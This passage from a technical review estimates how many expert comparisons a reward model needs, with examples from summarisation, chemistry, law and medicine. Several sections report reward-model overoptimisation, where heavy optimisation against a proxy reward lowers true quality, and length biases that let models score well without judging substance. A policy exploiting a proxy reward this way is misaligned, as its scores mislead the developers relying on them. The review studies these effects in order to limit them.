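With 71.4% agreement between experts, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against a single expert's labels is between 71.4% and 83%. The limit is 71.4% if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and 83% if every pair is equally hard. Lv and colleagues used majority votes of at least three experts, which could raise the limit to about 92% or more.

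A reward model's accuracy can exceed human agreement even if the model judges no better than an expert. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on scientists' ratings of research ideas, and it predicted the scientists' preferences with 62–69% accuracy, compared with 61.0% agreement among peer reviewers. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging conference papers, not the same ideas.

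### How large a test set must be

Even with perfect labels, measured accuracy varies with the choice of test pairs. For $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is $\pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is now the measured accuracy:

| Held-out pairs | 95% interval at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,331 (the size of LegalRewardBench) | ±2.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points |

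Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this formula understates the uncertainty of specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 30 out of 30 pairs right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while an exact calculation gives a range from 88% to 100%. Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

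Comparing two models takes far more data. Suppose one is 75% accurate and the other 77%, and the firm tests them on separate samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.02^2},$$

or about 7,000 pairs for each model. If those are the true accuracies and a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the measured gap shrinks to one point and the requirement rises to about 37,000 pairs each.

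### Testing both models on the same pairs

The firm can avoid most of this cost by giving both models the same pairs and analysing the difference on each one, as the AI company Anthropic recommends. An unusually hard set of pairs then lowers both scores and largely cancels out. Only the pairs on which the models choose different answers affect the result, so the requirement falls when the models mostly agree:

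| Design for detecting a 2-point gap | Pairs in total | Pairs on which the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 14,000 | Not applicable |
| Same pairs, models differ on 20% | 3,900 | 780 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 10% | 1,950 | 195 |

The last column suggests that the firm can save further by running both reward models on unlabelled pairs and asking its lawyers to judge only those on which the models differ. In the bottom row, about 195 expert judgements would be enough to compare the models, though not to estimate either one's accuracy.

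These intervals don't include the effect of choosing different annotators. When Jha switched from expert to crowd labels, the win rates of six language models shifted by a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The ranking did not change, but Jha estimates that the same shifts would displace at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

### Pairs that belong together

The formulas assume independent pairs, but a reward model's results on pairs that share a prompt are often correlated. An error about one case may lead it to misrank every pair of pleadings about that case. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose a test has 500 pairs, ten from each of 50 prompts, and the correlation is 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the test is as precise as one with about 180 independent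 pairs, and the interval at 70% accuracy is ±6.7 points instead of ±4. The firm can account for this by resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs, when it computes the interval.

It should also keep all of a prompt's pairs in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, a test draft may also appear in the training data, paired with a different draft, and the model's test accuracy will overstate how well it handles new cases. Bao and colleagues removed pairs whose outcome could be inferred from two other pairs, but pairs that share an idea are still not independent.

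Each annotator's comparisons also need to be entirely in training or entirely in testing if the reward model is meant to predict the judgements of people who did not label its training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* split its participants this way and reached 72.8% accuracy on 291 clear preferences. A firm with only four lawyers can hold out one at a time, but four results give only a rough idea of how well the model would predict a fifth lawyer's choices, even if each of the four has judged many pairs.

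## How do accuracy and policy quality grow as comparisons are added?

In most published experiments, each doubling of the data adds a similar, small amount to a reward model's held-out accuracy. The policies developers obtain from these models improve about as slowly.

### Accuracy per doubling

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of those comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

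At this rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds about 3.3 points, and another 5 points would take about 1.5 million comparisons. Replacing a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a 6.7-billion-parameter one helps about as much as collecting 15 times the data. A firm with few experts should therefore try a larger starting model before it pays for more labels.

The steady gains can't continue indefinitely, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. However, it was worse at recognising improvements that made a summary shorter. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a second group of people. When the edits also shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

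Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varied the KL penalty and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test with many dataset sizes, using a gold reward model instead of human judges.

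### Two formulas for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

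For best-of-N, they could calculate the KL divergence from the starting policy directly as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, where the logarithm is natural. It is 0.6 for best-of-4, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

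The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both take different values for the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If a better reward model halves $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the peak gold reward doubles, and the policy reaches it at four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

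Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty slowed the policy's movement, much like stopping training early, but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. This result may depend on the training settings, but it is some evidence against substituting the penalty for the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues proved useful.

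More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less regularly with the amount of data, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for the effect of data on them.

### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster.

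One possible explanation was that small datasets simply gave the models too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which takes as many steps as one pass through 8,000. Chance corresponds to a loss of 0.693:

| Training data | Held-out loss | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
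| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra passes made no difference to the gold reward, while the fresh comparisons raised it substantially.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not be a general minimum. Larger models did not cross it much earlier than smaller ones. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspected it was an artefact of their set-up. They also used GPT-3 models and many kinds of instructions, whereas a newer language model that already represents legal arguments well might need fewer comparisons in a single field. Still, if a firm's first 1,000 comparisons yield a model near chance, that does not mean the task is impossible to learn.

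### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula for the amount of data. They study a simplified world with a long list of possible answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If a policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point and can use $M$ comparisons, its average gain in gold reward is at most

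$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives two limits separately, and the smaller one applies. For the limit from $K$, the proof starts with a policy that ignores rewards, whose average gain is zero. A standard inequality shows that moving this policy by $K$ raises the average gain by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

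$M$ sets a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the others. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could only pick the best of them, and the highest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this bound. They take $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair once and choose the highest-ranked answer that is relevant, or the best of a random subset if $K$ is small. For large budgets, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of always favouring the better answer, ranking the answers by their share of wins gives the same result once there are enough answers.

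Rewards in the simplified world are independent, so comparing two pleadings gives no information about a third. That world is therefore more like the fixed list of drafts than like a reward model. If quality instead depended on 20 known features, a few thousand comparisons would be enough to score any pleading quite accurately, and after that, only $K$ would limit the gain. So the theorem doesn't set an upper limit for real reward models, and the evidence for the formula comes from experiments.

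### Testing the formula

For those experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena users, drew 600 answers to each from a small language model, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then chose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N.

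They fitted four curves to the results, each with an intercept and a slope. The table gives the share of the variation that each curve explains under best-of-N:

| Reward model and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, clean labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
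| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The predicted form did significantly better for the two larger reward models with clean labels, but for the smallest model the difference could be chance. The choice matters little to a firm with a few thousand comparisons, but it matters more for extrapolation. With 100 times the largest dataset, the $\log M$ curve predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve predicts 59%.

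In the noisy runs, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the clean ones. Two annotators this noisy would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, near the bottom of the range for the human datasets described earlier. Growth followed the same slow pattern even with this much disagreement, although the fit was looser.

These experiments also cast some doubt on the threshold near 2,000. The ten reward models behind each curve were evenly spaced in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so about three had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If added data had made no difference among those three, the fit would probably have been lower than 0.992.

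The gain may be lower in practice because Aouad and colleagues chose the best N using the gold reward, which a firm cannot see. They also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which can move the policy towards answers that the comparisons cover poorly. Their second method, exponential tilting, imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers, but those answers still come from the starting policy, which also generated the training answers.

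Aouad and colleagues' experiments used data with unusually little variety. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and a dataset of 30,000 comparisons covered only 100. A firm that collects one comparison from each of 1,000 case files has far more variety than they had at that size, and may do better than their curve suggests.

### What ten times the data buys

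If $K$ is large enough for the data to be the limit, the theory puts the gain roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(pM)}$. It also recommends setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Both numbers depend on $p$, which stands in loosely for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another:

| Comparisons | Gain relative to 1,000, if $p = 1$ | $K$ supported, if $p = 1$ | Gain relative to 1,000, if $p = 0.01$ | $K$ supported, if $p = 0.01$ |
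|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 6.2 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 9.2 | 1.41 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.29 | 11.5 | 1.73 | 6.9 |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the gain from the reward model by 15% in one case and 41% in the other. Increasing it again to 100,000 adds 12% or 22%.

For a small dataset, the recommended $K$ is too uncertain to use directly. With 1,000 comparisons, a $K$ of 6.9 would permit best-of-2,700, but a $K$ of 2.3 only best-of-26. A firm cannot directly measure $p$, so it should start with a small $N$ and have its lawyers check whether a larger $N$ still improves the drafts.

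The theory is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises $\log(pM)$ by 2.3, whatever $p$ is, and raises the logarithm in the achievable gain by half as much. For best-of-N, N can therefore grow by a factor of about 3 to 10. If best-of-16 worked best with 1,000 comparisons, the firm could try values of N between 50 and 160 with 10,000.

### Millions of comparisons

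The largest datasets show that quantity helps only if the labels are good. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People verified a small part using search engines and other tools. Language models, guided by those human examples, labelled more of the data, and reward models helped filter the rest.

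In an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons produced a model no better than the initial one. Adding checked comparisons kept improving the results. About 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also compared methods of human checking. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With written guidance for each comparison and access to search engines and other tools, they raised it to 74.2. The annotators worked on three different subsets, which could account for a difference of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the larger gain is not. For a law firm, giving annotators time to look up the cited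 precedents may help more than collecting more comparisons.

A model trained on a small, careful dataset can also score almost as well on an easy test as one trained on a huge dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 comparisons, each judged by three to five people, after discarding those on which annotators disagreed. Using the comparisons alone, the model scored between 91.5 and 92.7 on RewardBench, and with ratings of individual answers and a further adjustment it reached 94.1. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on nearly 4,000 times as many comparisons, and it scored 96.4. But across seven benchmarks, most of them newer and harder, they measured an average of 71.6 for the model trained on the smaller dataset and 85.8 for their own.

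What keeps improving with scale depends on the skill. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built 15 million comparisons from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters:

| Skill tested | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and answers that miss the point | Steady improvement at every model size |
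| Recognising correct answers in mathematics, code and science | Steady improvement at 72 billion parameters, little at 7 billion, none at 1.5 billion |
| Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 prefer | Early levelling off or decline at every size |

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the last row. Very early in training, their models relied heavily on length, with 82% accuracy on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Most of the later improvement came on the second group. As the models relied less on length, their predictions agreed less with test labels that favored it. But style cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the test set with expert labels also did not grow with the data, and adjusting for style made little difference there.

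This is worrying for a firm that wants to predict its lawyers' taste. It is more encouraging for a firm whose lawyers mostly penalise identifiable mistakes, such as an invented precedent or a missing element of an offence, provided the training data contain enough examples of those mistakes.

General comparisons can also replace some specialised ones. A model that Wang and colleagues trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on the whole site. They also fine-tuned their 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without the forum training:

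| Fine-tuning comparisons | Accuracy on human preferences, without and with forum training | Accuracy on code, without and with forum training |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 64.8%, 66.7% | 60.8%, 69.3% |
| About 100,000 | 65.1%, 66.9% | 67.3%, 70.2% |
| About 800,000 | 68.1%, 68.9% | 72.2%, 73.5% |

On code, forum training plus 7,000 comparisons did better than 100,000 comparisons without it. The benefit was much smaller with 800,000. (The three datasets differ in quality and content, so the rows do not form a true learning curve.)

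This first stage does not require human labels. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained models to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, then used human rankings. Performance improved predictably with more computation in the first stage, but this does not establish how many human rankings the second stage needs.

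### Fitting a curve to a pilot

A firm can estimate where its own learning curve will flatten by training on part of the data from a pilot, then on more of it, and extrapolating. It can't read this point off a published curve, even one from the same field. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes extrapolating in this way to decide when further labelling is no longer worth the cost.

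Suppose the firm has 2,000 training comparisons and a separate test set. It trains reward models on 500, 1,000 and all 2,000, repeating the smaller sizes with different random selections of case files and averaging the results. It then fits a curve such as

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = c - a\,n^{-b},$$

where $c$ is the level at which the curve would finally flatten, and $a$ and $b$ describe the distance from it and how fast it shrinks.

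If the three accuracies are 62%, 65% and 67%, the second doubling of the data added two-thirds as much as the first. The fitted curve extrapolates this pattern, so it reaches 69.8% with 16,000 comparisons and levels off at 71%. If the middle measurement had been 64.5% instead, both doublings would have added 2.5 points, the curve would show no levelling off, and the forecast for 16,000 would be 74.5%. The two forecasts for 4,000 comparisons are only about a point apart, at 68.3% and 69.5%.

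No realistic test set is large enough to reliably detect a half-point difference in accuracy. Even if both reward models judge the same pairs and disagree on only 10% of them, the test would need about 31,000 pairs. The held-out loss can help because it also reflects changes in the score gap between two drafts that don't affect which one scores higher. The firm can also use its estimate of label noise to work out the highest accuracy the labels allow, and reject any curve that levels off above it.

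Other fields have had mixed success with such forecasts. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolation from pilots has varied in accuracy in medicine, and that it worked better when researchers added similar data from elsewhere. *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning* (2022) tested a method that predicts which of five ranges contains the required amount of data. With pilots of varying size, the method chose the right range 39% of the time and came within one range of it 75% of the time.

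Two refinements make the uncertainty easier to handle. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) combines several simple curve shapes, so that the forecast depends less on any one of them. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) forecasts a range of accuracies for 2, 10 or 50 times the data instead of a single best curve. If the range at ten times the pilot is wide, the firm has reason not to sign a contract for that many labels.

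Curves can also change shape outside the range of dataset sizes in the pilot. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) notes that the power law breaks down for very small datasets, and Gao and colleagues' reward models would have given a nearly flat curve below 2,000 comparisons. With far more data, the training loss of Wang and colleagues' largest forum model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million examples. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, describes them in its full title as "More Ill-Behaved Than Previously Thought".

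The safest plan is therefore to extrapolate the curve to twice the current amount of data, collect enough to reach that amount, and fit the curve again. A forecast for ten times the pilot data can help in judging whether a larger project is plausible, but it should not be used to set the budget.

The forecast also holds only while the firm collects and uses comparisons as it did in the pilot, so a change to either method requires a new curve. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 pairs that each included the best of 16 answers gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs that each included the better of two. *ResponseRank* reports that also training on the strength of each preference matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer comparisons.

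The firm could also plot policy quality by having each pilot reward model pick the best of several drafts and asking lawyers to compare that pick with a random draft. If lawyers prefer the pick 60% of the time, the firm needs about 190 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the 5% significance level. By the same standard, showing that a larger dataset raised the rate from 60% to 62% would take about 9,300 judgements for each reward model, more than most firms could afford to collect for training.

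## What have reward models trained for one specialised field needed?

Teams have trained specialised reward models on anything from 181 comparisons to more than 700,000. Most of them trained once, on all the data they had, so their totals don't show whether half as many comparisons would have done. The best-documented cases look like this:

| Field | Who judged | Training comparisons | Starting point | Did the team vary the amount? |
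|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | 35 chemists | About 5,000 | Small network, no prior training | Yes, after every 1,000 |
| Candidate drugs for one protein | One chemist | 960 | Statistical model of four properties | No |
| Chinese law | GPT-5.2, given reference answers | 6,000 or 39,000 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Two sizes only |
| Criminal law of Victoria | Language models | 940 | Gemma 2-2B and Ministral-8B | No |
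| Short stories | Reddit users, through votes | 43,827 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Three datasets, filtered differently |
| Interface design | 21 designers | 181 | Existing scorer of web pages | No |
| Medical questions | Not stated | 3,000 | Llama-3-8B | Not on medical data |
| Impact of scientific papers | Citation counts | 720,341 | Qwen3, 4 and 30 billion parameters | Tracked accuracy during training |

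### Two results from medicinal chemistry

The most complete learning curve comes from the drug company Novartis. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) asked 35 Novartis chemists which of two molecules they would rather pursue in an early search for drugs. The researchers kept the question vague to capture the chemists' intuition quickly.

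In two trial rounds, Choung and colleagues had 9 and then 14 chemists judge the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the other, equivalent to two chemists making the same choice 70% and 66% of the time. Chemists matched their own earlier choices about 80% of the time. Some complained about having to choose between two molecules with obviously toxic parts, so the team filtered out such molecules before going on.

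The main study collected more than 5,000 judgements over several months, with one chemist judging each pair. After each batch of 1,000, the team retrained a small neural network that took in more than 2,000 numbers describing each molecule's structure and properties. On held-out fifths of the data, the network's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, rose from 0.60 with 1,000 comparisons to over 0.74 with 5,000. If the predicted score gaps are roughly normally distributed, pairwise accuracy rose from about 57% to 68%, or 4.5 percentage points per doubling of the data. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models for summaries gained 1.1 points per doubling, but they started from pretrained language models and at least 8,000 comparisons, so they had probably already made the easiest gains.

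That curve was still rising at 5,000 pairs, but on the pairs from the trial rounds, the AUROC stayed near 0.75 after the third batch. Choung and colleagues suggest that the trial sets were too small to show further improvement. The model may also have been approaching the limit set by how often the chemists agreed with each other. At that rate of agreement, even a perfect model would match one chemist's choices between 68% and 80% of the time, and this model already predicted a chemist's choices about as well as a colleague would.

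The team also used the scores to steer a program that generates molecules. They found it best to stop once the scores reached the edge of the training data's range, because beyond that the program began to produce odd or invalid molecules. So a model that predicts chemists' choices reasonably well can still be overoptimised.

In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) got higher accuracy from far fewer comparisons. Their system, CheapVS, searches a library of molecules for ones that might act on a particular protein. For EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target, the model received only four properties of each molecule: predicted binding strength, weight, solubility in fat and half-life. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar scores to molecules with similar properties. After training on 960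 comparisons, it correctly predicted 80.4% of another 240. Gao and colleagues' reward models stayed near chance when trained on fewer than 2,000.

A weighted sum of the four properties predicted only 61% of the chemist's choices. Adding products of two, three and four properties raised this to 74%, which suggests that how much the chemist valued one property depended on the others.

In the full search, one chemist made 2,200 comparisons, 200 per round, in about 10 hours, or 16 seconds per comparison. After screening 6% of a library of 100,000 molecules, CheapVS had found about 42% of 37 known EGFR drugs, compared with 22% for a search based on binding strength alone. The test may favour the method somewhat, because the chemist could see each molecule's structure and might have recognised known drugs.

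CheapVS had to predict only one judge's preferences, and it used four inputs where the Novartis model used more than 2,000. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so the shorter list alone could explain most of the difference from Novartis's total. But the narrow set of inputs also limits the model's use. Dang and colleagues could not simply reuse the EGFR model for a protein in the brain, because they needed a different set of properties, including whether a molecule can get from the blood into the brain.

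### Legal comparisons that added little

Huang and colleagues collected legal questions with authoritative answers and drew six responses to each from two language models. GPT-5.2 scored the responses against the reference answer, and the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question as a comparison. This produced 6,000 comparisons from the existing LegalDelta collection and 33,000 from judicial exam questions.

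They then trained scalar reward models, the ordinary Bradley–Terry kind, and generative ones, which learned to write verdicts through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct ones. The table gives their accuracy on LegalRewardBench:

| Reward model | Starting from Qwen3-8B | Starting from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, used as a judge | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Untrained, shown a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
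| Scalar, 6,000 comparisons | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Scalar, 39,000 comparisons | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative, 6,000 comparisons | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative, 39,000 comparisons | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Qwen3-8B could already judge legal answers fairly well, and a scalar reward model built from it did worse than the original even after training on 39,000 comparisons. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, 6,000 comparisons raised the scalar model's accuracy by 7 points, and another 33,000 made no real difference. The generative reward models benefited from the larger dataset, but with 6,000 comparisons one barely improved on its starting model and the other did worse than its own.

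Showing the untrained Qwen3-8B a reference answer helped twice as much as the best training run, but a firm can do this only where someone has already written a correct answer. A reference answer didn't help Qwen3-8B on the drafting tasks, where accuracy was 70.6% without one and 69.0% with one. There are many ways to write a good pleading, so one example may be a poor guide to the quality of another.

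Errors in GPT-5.2's labels are probably not the main reason for the small gains. With a reference answer, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human-verified label on 88.7% of the benchmark's pairs, and the best and worst of six responses should usually be easier to tell apart than those pairs. The scalar design doesn't explain the small gains either, since a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that also started from Qwen3-8B but was trained on general comparisons scored 78.1%.

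I think poor coverage is the more likely explanation. The training responses came from two models, while the test responses came from about 30. Most of the larger dataset came from exams, but the benchmark includes long case files. Adding the exam comparisons lowered one scalar model's accuracy on document-understanding tasks from 73.3% to 64.5%. The type of data changed along with the amount, so the results at the two dataset sizes don't form a true learning curve.

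Huang and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well a reward model chooses answers. They ranked ten reward models by benchmark accuracy, and again by the quality of the answers each picked in the best-of-4 test described at the start. The rank correlation was 0.98, and only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places.

This is encouraging, but the ten models' accuracies ranged from 67% to 85%, and a firm will usually choose between models that are much closer in accuracy. The test was small, involved very light optimisation (choosing among four answers), and left out the models that Huang and colleagues had trained themselves. Across the ten models, 18 points of accuracy corresponded to 3.4 points of answer quality. At that rate, the 3.3 points of accuracy gained in the best training run would improve the selected answers by only about 0.6 points.

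### Better pairs instead of more pairs

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, from the Australian legal project, uses a different benchmark that is also called LegalRewardBench. It covers answers based on retrieved passages. If the passages don't contain the answer, the reward model should prefer a response that declines to give one. Training on 940 comparisons raised Ministral-8B's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%.

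Differences in length were interfering with training. A refusal takes one sentence and an unsupported answer may take several paragraphs, so a model can learn to favour a certain length without learning to check the evidence. The team rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the length and structure of good answers while keeping their faults. Accuracy then rose to 81.8%, and Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model, reached 81.1%. The test had only 156 pairs, but a 20-point gain is too large to be noise. Some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself, since the new refusals followed templates that a model could learn to recognise.

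Reddit votes on short stories have similar biases. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. But stories posted earlier had more time to collect votes, and the longer story won 65% of the time. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, then removed pairs until long stories won no more often than short ones. This left 43,827 training comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on them.

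Much larger datasets did worse without this filtering. A 1-billion-parameter model levelled off at 65% with 395,000 comparisons that ignored posting times, and at 70% with 1.03 million that took account of posting times but not length. The same model scored higher with the filtered data. The test pairs were also balanced for length, so models that prefer long stories score lower on them even if readers share that preference. Even so, a million easily collected comparisons were clearly less useful here than 44,000 carefully chosen ones.

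Fein and colleagues then had the 8-billion-parameter model rank 64 new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers preferred its top-ranked story 57% of the time and its bottom-ranked story 41% of the time, a small margin between the first and last of 64 stories. The training stories were all written by Reddit users, so they may have represented language models' writing poorly.

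Experts can also provide more information per comparison. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) had 21 designers spend 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, or nearly four hours of expert time per task. In the simplest task, they picked the better of two interfaces. In the others, they criticised or edited a single interface, and the improved version counted as preferred to the original. (A language model made the improvements when designers had only commented.) Other experts then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which version was supposed to be better:

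| What designers did | Number collected | Other experts preferred the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the better of two interfaces | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Wrote comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Marked parts of the screen and commented on them | 181 | 63.6% |
| Edited the interface | 64 | 76.1% |

The direct choices barely predicted what other experts would prefer, partly because the team had already removed the obviously bad interfaces. The reward model that most improved the interface generator was trained on the 181 marked-up screens, along with pairs that an existing web page scorer had labelled automatically. The model also started from that scorer, and the team trained only its last layer.

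A law firm could collect comparisons in the same way. When a partner corrects a junior lawyer's draft, the corrected version and the original form a pair, and the edits show what the partner objected to.

### Three thousand medical comparisons

The most impressive result from a small dataset is in medicine, but it is also one of the hardest to trust. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) used patients' questions and answers from iCliniq, an online medical consultation site, mostly from a single specialty or disease area. They trained on 3,000 comparisons and tested on 500, but do not say who decided which answers were better. Llama-3-8B scored 51% as a judge without training on these comparisons, 68% after ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and 83% with their own method. GPT-4o scored 81% without training on them, and 500 test pairs are too few to distinguish that from 83%.

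GFRIEND gets several training examples out of each of its 3,000 expert judgements. The language model generates several reasoned verdicts on each pair of answers without access to the expert's label. Verdicts that match the label count as good and the rest as bad. The method pairs every good verdict with every bad one, so two good verdicts and three bad ones make six training pairs. It gives more weight to pairs in which the model generated either or both verdicts with high confidence.

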